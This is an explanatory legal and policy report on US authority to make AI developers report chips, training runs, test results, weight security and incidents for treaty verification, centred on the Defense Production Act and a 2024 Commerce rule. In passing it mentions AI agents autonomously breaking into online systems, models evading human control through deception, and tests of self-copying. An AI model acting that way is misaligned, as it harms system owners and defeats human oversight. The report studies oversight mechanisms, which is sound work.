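# US legal authority to compel AI developers to disclose data for treaty verification

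## What a treaty would need from AI companies, and how US law creates duties

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), governments might promise to keep the training of new models below a certain size, or to warn each other when an AI system gets out of control. In the United States, however, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable models and hold most of the information that would show whether the country was keeping its promises. This treaty data includes how many chips a company runs, how large a model it has trained and what it found when it tested that model. The government would need a legal way to obtain the data and a further legal ground for sharing it with anyone abroad.

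The United States and China already face a small version of this problem. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, who works on Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report such incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side notifies the other. One likely trigger, he thought, was an AI agent that acted on its own and broke into websites or other online systems in one of the two countries. If a private company runs that agent and no law requires it to report the break-in, the US government may have nothing to report to China.

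### The facts a verifier would ask for

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides the task of checking another country's compliance into two parts. The verifier, meaning the state or agency that does the checking, must establish that every large-scale use of computing power the country has declared complies with the rules, and that the country has no undeclared large-scale use. The first part includes checking that companies really did what they declared, because a company could hide forbidden training by declaring it as permitted training, running a finished model for users (inference) or work unrelated to AI.

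A verifier can learn little from a company's report of its training runs without also knowing how many chips the company has. Rules on training usually apply above a training compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, most often 10^26. Suppose a company has a computing cluster (a set of networked chips in one place that can train a model together) of 30,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is roughly what Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, manages in practice. The cluster performs 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches 10^26 after about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days. If the company declares one such run in a year, the verifier still needs an account of the other 269 days, which is enough time for two more runs of the same size. Neither the training report nor the chip count would help the verifier with an undeclared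 cluster.

From this reasoning, and from what governments have begun to discuss, one can draw up a short list of treaty data.

| Treaty data | What a company would report | Why a verifier would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and clusters | The number and type of its AI chips, and their location | To work out how much training could have taken place, and where to look |
| Training runs above a threshold | The operations used, the dates and the cluster | To compare the run with the agreed limit |
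| Test results | What the company found when it tested a model for dangerous abilities, and how it tested | To apply rules that depend on what a model can do, whatever its size |
| Security of model weights | How the company protects the files of numbers that make up a trained model | To judge whether a thief could run a copy outside any declared cluster |
| Incidents | Serious failures, break-ins and losses of control | To warn the other side, or to ask it for an explanation |

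The first two rows follow from the accounting of computing power. Tests and incidents have come up in diplomacy. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. This would require much less disclosure than exchanging results, since two governments can compare methods without any company giving up a finding about its own model. The two countries made a firmer commitment on incidents by agreeing to a communication channel, but according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information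 each side would share. Weight security has the least support of the five and is included by inference, because a limit on who may run a model does little good once someone has stolen a copy.

### Collecting, inspecting and passing on

American law treats separately three powers that discussions of treaty verification often conflate. The power to collect lets the government require a company to submit information. The power to inspect lets officials enter a data center to check whether that information is true. The power to pass on lets the government give a company's data to another state or to a treaty body. Congress can grant any one of these powers without granting the others.

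Tax law shows that the authority to collect information doesn't always include the authority to share it. The Internal Revenue Service collects returns from almost every US company, but federal law makes those returns confidential. The Service can share them with a foreign tax authority under a tax treaty only because Congress wrote a specific exception. If an AI reporting law had no comparable provision, officials could collect all the required data but lack clear authority to share it with the treaty partner.

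How much a treaty would rely on inspection depends partly on technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for countries to check claims about each other's AI work and concludes that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible. It argues that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centers, can often take their place. Diplomats therefore need not wait for better hardware, but relying on access makes the legal work harder. Entering a company's building is a larger intrusion than asking it to fill in a form, and a government that could only collect declarations could not check them on site.

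Who does the checking also matters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two models from nuclear arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies multilateral agreements as a third party, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance directly. An American AI company might accept a visit from its own government but object strongly to one from Chinese officials. Foreign inspectors also take home information about the data center they visit, so a foreign inspection needs the power to pass data on as well as the power to enter. Triolo told VOA that the durability of even a simple incident channel would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

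### How a duty comes to bind a company

A company in the United States has to give the government information only if someone with legal authority has created a duty to do so. That authority nearly always comes from Congress.

The simplest way to create a duty is by statute. Congress passes a bill, the President signs it (or Congress overrides his veto), and companies must then comply or face the penalties in the act. Congress rarely settles the technical details itself, so it would more likely tell an agency to collect information about large training runs and let the agency decide what counts as large, how often companies must report, and on what form.

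The agency makes those decisions by regulation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. The act exempts rules from this process to the extent that they involve a foreign affairs function, and a government in a hurry to carry out a treaty might try to invoke that exemption. A valid final rule has the force of law, but it cannot exceed the authority Congress delegated, and a company that thinks the agency has gone too far can ask a court to set the rule aside.

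An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch. It can tell a department to use a power that Congress has already granted. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act in 2023 to require reports from AI developers. An order cannot put a new duty on a private company unless a statute or one of the President's own constitutional powers supports it. The standard authority is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

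Agencies can also use subpoenas, which are demands to a particular company for documents or testimony. An agency needs statutory authority to issue one, and if the company refuses to comply, the agency usually has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Subpoenas are useful for obtaining existing records in an investigation, such as the logs of a training run that officials suspect a company of concealing, but they are a poor way to collect the quarterly figures that a verifier would want from the whole industry.

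### Why a treaty does not create the duty by itself

Article VI of the Constitution makes treaties, like federal statutes, the supreme law of the land, but most treaties do not bind American companies from the day they take effect, and an AI treaty might not either. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), courts distinguish between self-executing treaties, which operate as domestic law without implementing legislation, and non-self-executing treaties, which require a further legislative act before a court can give them effect.

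The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for murder. Nobody had told him that the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations gave him the right to have his consulate informed of his arrest. Mexico sued the United States in the International Court of Justice over his case and others. In its 2004 *Avena* judgment, the court found that the United States had violated the convention and held that 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín, were entitled to review and reconsideration of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum that, according to Oxford University Press's summary of the case, ordered the states to treat the judgment as binding, but Texas refused.

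The Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five of the six, stated a rule quoted in Brooklyn Law School's *Treaty Research Guide*. A treaty may commit the country internationally, but it becomes domestic law only if Congress has passed a statute to implement it, or if its wording shows an intention to make it self-executing and the Senate approved it on that basis. The Court looked for that intention mainly in the treaty's text. The convention's Optional Protocol, the UN Charter and the Statute of the International Court of Justice might have given the *Avena* judgment force in American courts, but the Court found that none of them was self-executing, and Congress had not implemented any of them by statute. The President could not give the judgment that force either, because turning a non-self-executing obligation into domestic law is a task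 for Congress.

The United States still owed Mexico the obligation under international law, but no American court could enforce it. Similarly, if the President promised in an AI treaty that American companies would declare every run above 10^26 operations, and the Senate agreed, a company that declared nothing might still break no American law. Bush's memorandum concerned state courts rather than private firms, but the same reasoning applies, because a President who cannot turn such a promise into law for Texas has no better claim to do so for an AI developer.

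Some scholars object that the Framers expected treaties to take effect as law without further legislation. *Medellín* leaves room for that where the text is clear enough, so negotiators could in principle write an AI treaty that bound companies directly. Such a treaty would be unusual because it would have to name an agency, set deadlines and describe forms. On the prevailing view, it also could not create a federal crime or spend public money without an act of Congress. Negotiators who wanted working duties would probably ask for an implementing statute, which turns a treaty's promises into obligations for people and companies inside the country.

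The type of agreement affects how easily that statute can be enacted. A treaty made under Article II of the Constitution needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The House of Representatives has no vote on it, so the Senate can approve a non-self-executing treaty years before both chambers pass the legislation that gives it effect at home. A congressional-executive agreement, the usual form for trade deals, needs a simple majority in both chambers, and a single act can approve the agreement and change domestic law to match. But if Congress only authorizes the President in advance to negotiate and sign, his signature creates no new duty for companies.

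A sole executive agreement rests on the President's own powers and needs no vote in Congress. Courts have given such agreements domestic effect in a few areas, especially the settlement of claims against foreign governments. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the suspension of American companies' lawsuits against Iran under the agreement that ended the hostage crisis, partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements. Reporting duties for AI developers have no comparable history, so a President who signed an AI agreement alone would need to base those duties on an existing statute.

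### Where the US–China talks stand

No treaty requires AI companies to supply this kind of data, and talks between the United States and China have not come close to producing one. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. After that month's summit, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks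 included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. UDN gave the 27th as the date of the next round of the dialogue, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column of 24 November, still described that round as due in November. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

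### Four positions on where the duty should come from

Some argue that the President should use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute on industry and national defense, because section 705 already lets him require information from private persons. Opponents of compulsion under the DPA would rely on voluntary disclosure by companies. Another approach builds on state transparency laws, chiefly those of California, New York and Illinois, which make large AI developers publish or file safety information. Others want Congress to pass a statute that creates disclosure duties specifically for treaty verification, as it did for chemical weapons in the CWC Implementation Act of 1998.

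## The case that the President can already require reports

The Biden administration believed it could make AI developers report to the government without a new law. In January 2024 Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, told a Hoover Institution event that her department had turned to the Defense Production Act for "a survey requiring companies to share with us" each new large language model they trained, together with its safety results. The word "survey" indicates that the legal basis was section 705 of the Act, under which Commerce has long sent American companies compulsory questionnaires about what they can supply for national defense. If section 705 also covers questions about training runs, a President who signed an AI treaty could begin collecting much of the treaty data without waiting for Congress.

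*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, sets out the legal case for this view. It reviews existing federal laws in order of their likely usefulness for overseeing advanced AI, starting with the Defense Production Act. Bullock and colleagues thought the Act had limits, and they expected a full system for licensing chips and models to need new legislation. But they argued that section 705 of the Act could in theory justify a broad range of efforts to track AI hardware and training, and that critics' published arguments against such use were legally dubious.

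### Whom the President may question, and how

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War and had reauthorized it 53 times by late 2023, according to *The AI Executive Order*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the reporting duties Biden imposed. The Act's best-known powers concern goods. For example, Presidents have used it to boost supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, speed up baby formula production in 2022, and send food and bottled water to Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Section 705, headed *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the President obtain the information he needs to administer the rest of the Act.

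The President may seek that information from "any person". Another section of the Act defines the term to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations and other organized groups, as well as state and local governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that carries out the surveys, reasoned in its regulation in the Federal Register (2015) that the word "includes" makes this list open-ended. Its surveys can therefore go to universities and nonprofit organizations as well as businesses, and to a supplier several transactions away from the product under study. On that reading, Commerce could question the developer that trained a model, the cloud company that owned the cluster and the firm that sold the chips. This would help a verifier, because a developer that left a training run out of its report would have to worry that its suppliers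 might have disclosed it in theirs.

Under the current regulation, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reproduces for survey recipients, a company cannot refuse to answer a survey because it has promised its customers confidentiality. A cloud provider therefore could not cite its contract with an AI developer as a reason to refuse. BIS may exempt some recipients, including those with no physical presence in the United States and those in business for less than a year. A newly founded AI company might ask for the second exemption, though BIS would not have to grant it.

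Section 705 lets the President obtain information, require reports, require companies to keep records, take sworn testimony and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". The President may do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The word "otherwise" leaves room for the method BIS uses most, a letter with a questionnaire attached.

Section 705 on its face covers both collection and inspection. The power to require record-keeping would let officials tell developers to preserve the logs of their training runs, which are needed to check a declaration later. The reference to premises gives American officials a statutory basis for entering a data center, although the section makes no provision for inspectors from another country. Under protections Congress added, a company can usually send a sworn copy of its records and keep the originals where they are, and anyone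 under subpoena may have a lawyer and make a record of the testimony.

The power lasts while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. Congress has to keep renewing the Act. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that Congress again extended expiring defense production authorities in a stopgap law of September 2026.

### What the information must be for

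Section 705 lets the President demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act and the rules made under it. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The addition helps those who want to use section 705 for AI, because officials can demand information just to study what the industry can do, without planning to buy, ration or subsidize anything, provided the study concerns national defense.

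Congress has defined that term far more widely than its ordinary meaning. As Morrison Foerster sets it out, national defense covers:

- military and energy production or construction
- help to foreign nations with their military or critical infrastructure
- homeland security, stockpiling and space
- emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law
- protecting and restoring critical infrastructure
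- any activity directly related to the programs on the list

The Stafford Act in turn defines emergency preparedness to include measures to "prepare for or minimize the effects of a hazard upon the civilian population". Someone who thinks an AI model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, or help an attacker shut down a power grid, could base an argument for the President's authority on several items in this list. Morrison Foerster did not say whether the argument would succeed, and treated the President's authority as the question to watch.

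Bullock and colleagues thought that section 705 of the Defense Production Act probably lets the President require reports from AI developers. They noted that the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, had listed advanced AI and safe AI among technologies potentially significant to national security, and that the Defense Department also treated AI as critical. Some critics objected that AI presented no national emergency, but Bullock and colleagues replied that section 705 does not require one. Others argued that the Act exists to promote production and cannot support safety rules that restrict it. Bullock and colleagues answered that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as molding or machining the parts. They cited a 2018 study of the supply chain for the C-17, a military transport aircraft, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conducted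 under section 705. The study devoted more than ten pages to what manufacturers paid for physical security and cybersecurity, so BIS could presumably also ask AI companies how they protect their model weights.

The argument is stronger for information than for most other things a government might want from an AI company. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an ultimatum to open its technology to unrestricted military use, and defense officials warned that they might invoke the Act. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that nobody had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. By contrast, the government has long used the Act to require companies to answer questions, and a clause in the Act expressly authorizes this.

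Treaty verification would require an argument that neither Biden's lawyers nor Bullock and colleagues had to make, because the definition of national defense does not mention checking compliance with an international agreement. The government would have to argue that it needed the facts for its own defense, for instance to assess what American AI companies could do and what dangers their models posed, and that it could then use the same facts to show that the country was complying with the treaty. That argument is easy to make for chip counts and training runs, which a defense planner would want to know about anyway, but it would be harder to make for information that mattered only to the other side, such as the exact layout of a data center that a foreign inspector wanted to compare with satellite pictures.

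### Conditions and penalties

Before officials use section 705, someone with proper authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry. Officials must also confirm that no federal "or other responsible agency" already has adequate and authoritative data. Congress told the President to issue regulations ensuring that both requirements are met, and BIS's survey regulation does this for BIS's own work. BIS also submits its surveys to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews the paperwork federal agencies impose on the public.

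Neither condition looks hard to meet for AI, since no federal agency keeps a register of large training runs. The condition on existing data could become harder to meet if states began to collect the same facts, because a company might argue that a state office was a "responsible agency" and that BIS should seek the data there first. BIS's regulation limits that argument because it counts only data already available to BIS.

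If a company ignores a survey, BIS can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores that too, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to comply, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. The Act also lets the government seek an injunction against any violation. Anyone who willfully fails to comply commits a crime and faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. General federal sentencing law raises the maximum fine for an organization to $200,000, which is still trivial compared with the cost of a large training run. The greater threats would be contempt fines, which a judge can keep adding until the company complies, and prison for its executives.

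### How the power reached Commerce

Section 705 gives the power to the President, who has delegated much of it to federal departments, mainly through Executive Order 13603. President Obama signed the order in March 2012, and Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) calls it the government's operating manual for the Act. BIS conducts its surveys under section 104 of the order. Section 802 of the order delegates decisions about the confidentiality of companies' submissions, and the Secretary of Commerce has assigned them to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS.

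President Trump has amended the order twice, in March and September 2026. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), a report on the September amendment, describes changes to who controls energy resources and who may give government contracts priority, but mentions no change to Commerce's surveys. In a separate order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus* (2026), Trump delegated several of the Act's powers, including the section 705 power to obtain information, to the Secretary of Agriculture to secure supplies of phosphorus and glyphosate weedkillers. This suggests that a President could easily draft a similar order for AI, though a court might not uphold it.

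### What Biden's order required

Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Biden's stated aim in the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. This wording clearly draws on the Act's definition of national defense. The order does not cite section 705 by number, but Bullock and colleagues note that its phrase "information, reports, or records" closely follows that section's wording.

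The duties applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Owners of large computing clusters had separate duties, whether or not they developed models.

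| Who had to report | What they had to report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Companies developing dual-use foundation models, or showing an intent to | Current and planned training, and how they protect it; who owns and holds the model weights, and how they protect those; results of safety tests, and what they did about them | More than 10^26 operations in training, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data |
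| Anyone acquiring, developing or possessing a large computing cluster | The existence and location of each cluster, and its total computing power | Machines in one data center, with networking of over 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second |

The test results came from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the government issued guidance on how to test, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's potential to copy itself. Of the facts a verifier would want, the order covered clusters, training runs, test results and the security of weights. It did not expressly require companies to report incidents, the subject on which the United States and China have since come closest to an arrangement.

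The thresholds applied only until Commerce set its own, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. They were high for 2023. Morrison Foerster calculated that the general threshold was about 318 times the roughly 3.14 × 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The firm also cited a *Time* report in which an official said the threshold would miss existing models but probably catch the next generation. The firm expected some companies to build models and clusters that fell just below the thresholds, as Nvidia had designed chips to stay under export limits.

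The cluster threshold left a larger gap. Nvidia's datasheet lists its H100 chip at 1,979 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a company would need about 50,500 of them in one data center to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations a second. The 30,000-chip cluster described earlier could finish a 10^26 run in about 96 days, but its theoretical maximum is only about 5.9 × 10^19, so its owner would not have had to declare it. In 8-bit arithmetic the chip is about twice as fast, which would put the same cluster above the threshold, and the order did not specify which arithmetic to count. Companies could have read the threshold differently in good faith, and a treaty that copied its wording would risk the same dispute between governments.

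Biological models pose the opposite problem, because their training runs can be very short. At the working speed assumed for that 30,000-chip cluster, a developer would pass 10^23 operations in a little over two hours. A verifier could not determine by counting chips whether such a run had taken place, so the government would depend almost entirely on the developer's own report.

### What companies reported in 2024

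Commerce met its deadline, at least formally. On 29 January 2024, Boak reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the administration was about to put the requirement into effect. The same day, Commerce announced on social media that companies had to report vital information, especially safety test results. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so two developers' results might have come from different tests.

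Little is public about what followed. According to Bullock and colleagues, by July 2024 Commerce had issued no public notice or proposed rule about the requirement and had given no further details of it. Boak did not say which companies had reported or how many. The public record from those months also does not show whether cluster owners answered or only model developers did, how much of the order's list Commerce asked about, or whether any company refused.

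Developers may have reported to BIS even without a published rule. A 2025 notice in the Federal Register describes a general clearance meant to let BIS run surveys quickly, and BIS writes directly to the recipients it selects. It could have questioned a handful of AI developers this way without telling the public. Researchers at Stanford, whom Bullock and colleagues cite, concluded in February 2024 from press reports and Commerce's statements that the requirement had taken effect. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly.

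The episode is a useful but limited legal precedent. A President claimed the power and a department acted on it, and by July 2024 nobody had challenged this in court, although Republican officials and technology lobbyists had raised the possibility of a lawsuit. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether section 705 could support it.

### Earlier compulsory surveys

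The older precedents are firmer. BIS's surveys are a large, routine program. A 2025 Federal Register notice estimated that 28,000 respondents a year would each spend 8 to 14 hours answering them, for a total of 308,000 hours. The notice listed responses as mandatory and cited section 705 as the legal authority.

Many of these surveys have covered high technology. Commerce published an assessment of the American AI sector in August 1994, and Bullock and colleagues found no later one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began a "Deep Dive" into the space industry in June 2012 and completed a study of supply chains for information and communications technology in February 2022. Its *Critical Facilities Survey* was compulsory for every location that contained a facility cleared by the Defense Security Service, the Pentagon agency that then oversaw contractors' handling of classified material.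 The program continues under Trump. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to 3D printing in defense production.

BIS's 2015 rule allows its surveys to cover research and development, sources of supply, manufacturing processes, customers, business strategy and finances. A company that gives only totals when BIS asked for specifics has not complied. By comparison, the number of chips in a data center or operations used in a training run seems like ordinary industrial information, and is arguably less sensitive than a list of customers.

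Biden's order departed from these precedents mainly in how long the duty lasted. An industrial-base survey describes an industry at a particular time, whereas AI companies had to report "on an ongoing basis", with no end date. Bullock and colleagues, who support the legal case, called this unusual. A treaty would need ongoing reporting, because a single survey cannot show that a country complied for the rest of the year. BIS could try sending the same survey every quarter, since section 705 sets no limit on how often it may ask. But the more regular the surveys became, the less they would resemble the earlier studies used as precedent.

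### Export controls and emergency powers

Supporters of using existing law also cite statutory powers over foreign trade, including export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which require a license to send certain goods, software and data abroad, including advanced chips to China. License applications can show the government who is buying chips and where they will go. Commerce is still extending these controls. In November, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* on a rule that restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more countries. But a chip sold by an American seller to an American data center needs no export license, so these controls would not cover most of the hardware a treaty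 partner would want to know about.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President regulate transactions that involve a foreign party or interest after he declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad. Biden used it in another part of Executive Order 14110, relying on a national emergency over cyberattacks that had been declared in 2015. He told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model on their machines, and Commerce had drafted such a rule by January 2024. These reports would help a verifier find foreign developers renting American chips, but they would not cover an American company that trained its own model in its own data center, because it would have no foreign customer to report.

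## What the 2024 Commerce Department rule would have collected

On 11 September 2024, BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required AI companies to report every quarter. The rule would have added a section to the regulation under which BIS already surveys American industry, and it relied on the same legal authority, section 705. BIS never brought it into force, and the new section does not appear in part 702 of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The proposal is still the most detailed design the federal government has produced for a standing duty of this kind, and anyone drafting reporting duties for a treaty would probably start from its text.

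In the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also disclosed that on 26 January 2024 it had issued a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the models covered by Biden's order. BIS called the survey a pilot in its press release on the rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). It did not say how many companies had received the survey. Under the proposed rule, companies that had completed it would have had to report only what had changed since.

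BIS presented the rule as a study of the defense industry. The agency argued that makers of military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know how many American companies could build the most capable models and how well those companies protected them. It wanted evidence that the models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and to learn of any dangerous abilities that a foreign adversary or a terrorist might exploit. BIS did not mention treaties, but a verifier would ask many of the same questions.

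### Who would have reported, and when

The duty applied to any "covered U.S. person", which meant US citizens and permanent residents, other individuals located in the United States, and organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. An American company might still have avoided the duty by training a model through a foreign subsidiary, which is usually a separate company formed under foreign law and which the definition did not mention. The definition also seems to have missed a foreign company that ran a data center in the United States without forming an American subsidiary, because location in the country counted only for individuals. A treaty that covered all computing power on American soil would need a broader definition.

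The rule would have required covered persons to notify BIS if they conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or if they acquired, developed or came into possession of a large computing cluster. They would also have had to report plans to do either within six months. Notices would have been due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, each covering the quarter just ended and plans for the six months after the due date.

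The notice could be short, because BIS would reply with detailed questions, which the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to send a fuller version, and BIS could keep returning it until it was complete. If BIS only wanted something clarified, the company would have seven days to respond and could ask for more time.

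A company that had filed a notice but had nothing further to report would still have had to email BIS a statement saying so each quarter. It could have stopped after seven consecutive statements, covering 21 months. A company that had never crossed a threshold would not have had to file anything. BIS therefore could not have told from its own files whether a company that filed nothing had nothing to report or had ignored the rule.

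BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each per year, or 83 hours a quarter, compared with 8 to 14 hours for an ordinary BIS survey.

### Which models and clusters counted

BIS kept the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations but left biological models, which had a lower threshold, to "a separate survey". The developer of a biological model would not have had to file a quarterly notice unless its training run passed 10^26 operations, so the regular reports would have missed most biological runs.

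BIS changed the order's definition of a cluster more. It raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, which would have excluded some clusters with slower connections, and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center. Dropping that requirement could have brought in clusters spread over several sites, but the text still referred to "data center networking" and did not specify whether a link between two sites qualified.

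The minimum computing speed stayed at 10^20 operations a second, but BIS specified that companies should count it "without sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut in which a chip skips some multiplications by zero. Nvidia's headline speed for the H100 includes this shortcut, without which the chip performs about half as many operations a second. An owner would therefore need about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic. Like the order, the rule did not specify which arithmetic to use, but the 30,000-chip cluster would now have fallen short in 8-bit arithmetic as well as 16-bit.

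BIS defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. It did not say whether companies should add together the operations used in each stage. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and another 4 × 10^25 for fine-tuning could claim to have conducted two runs below the threshold, even though the model had taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations in all. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, also objected to this definition in its comments on the rule and asked BIS to list the activities that companies did not have to report (CCIA 2024). BIS did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, counts as two operations.

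### One training run against the calendar

Suppose a company is building a cluster with a theoretical maximum just over 10^20 operations a second and expects to have it ready on 1 April. It would have to notify BIS by the previous 15 October, because that notice covers plans up to 15 April. At its maximum speed, the cluster would complete 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of the maximum, the same number of operations would take 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

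If the company starts such a run on 25 April, it will end around 24 May. What BIS learns in time depends on when the company decided to do the run.

| | Company had planned the run by 15 April | Company decided on 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Notice due | 15 April, ten days before the run starts | 15 July, 52 days after it ends |
| Detailed answers due, if BIS sends its questions at once | 15 May, nine days before the run ends | 14 August, 82 days after it ends |

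If the cluster ran at its maximum speed, training would end around 6 May, and BIS might not have detailed answers in time, even about a run the company had declared in advance. At the more realistic speed, the company could fit three consecutive unplanned runs between the April and July notices. It would also have a reason to call a run unplanned, since BIS would struggle to prove when the company had decided on it.

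Slower clusters leave less room for this. The 30,000-chip cluster needs 96 days to reach 10^26 operations, and consecutive filing dates are at most 92 days apart, so any such run would be under way on at least one of them. The quarterly calendar therefore worked for clusters of about that size but became less effective as clusters grew. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, recommended setting the interval between reports in proportion to the length of typical large training runs. It also recommended that companies tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week, if they decided on a large run they had not declared. Otherwise, MIRI warned, developers might have an incentive to start risky runs just after filing.

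Several other commenters wanted faster notice. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed extra reports to catch breakthroughs that quarterly ones might miss. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, suggested a five-day deadline for reporting major improvements with imminent implications for national defense. BIS had defended the quarterly schedule as a balance between timely information and a routine that companies could plan around. Requiring notice of unplanned runs would upset that balance little, because a company that planned its training properly would rarely have to give it.

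### How much treaty data the rule covered

| Treaty data | What BIS would have received | What might have been missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and clusters | Notice of each new cluster above the threshold | Location and chip types, unless BIS asked; smaller clusters |
| Training runs | Notice of past and planned runs above 10^26, and how the company protected them | Smaller runs, including most biological ones |
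| Test results | Results of relevant red-team tests, and the safety measures the company took | Results of tests the company chose not to run |
| Security of model weights | Who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them | Independent evidence that the protections worked |
| Incidents | Answers to any question BIS chose to ask | A duty to report promptly |

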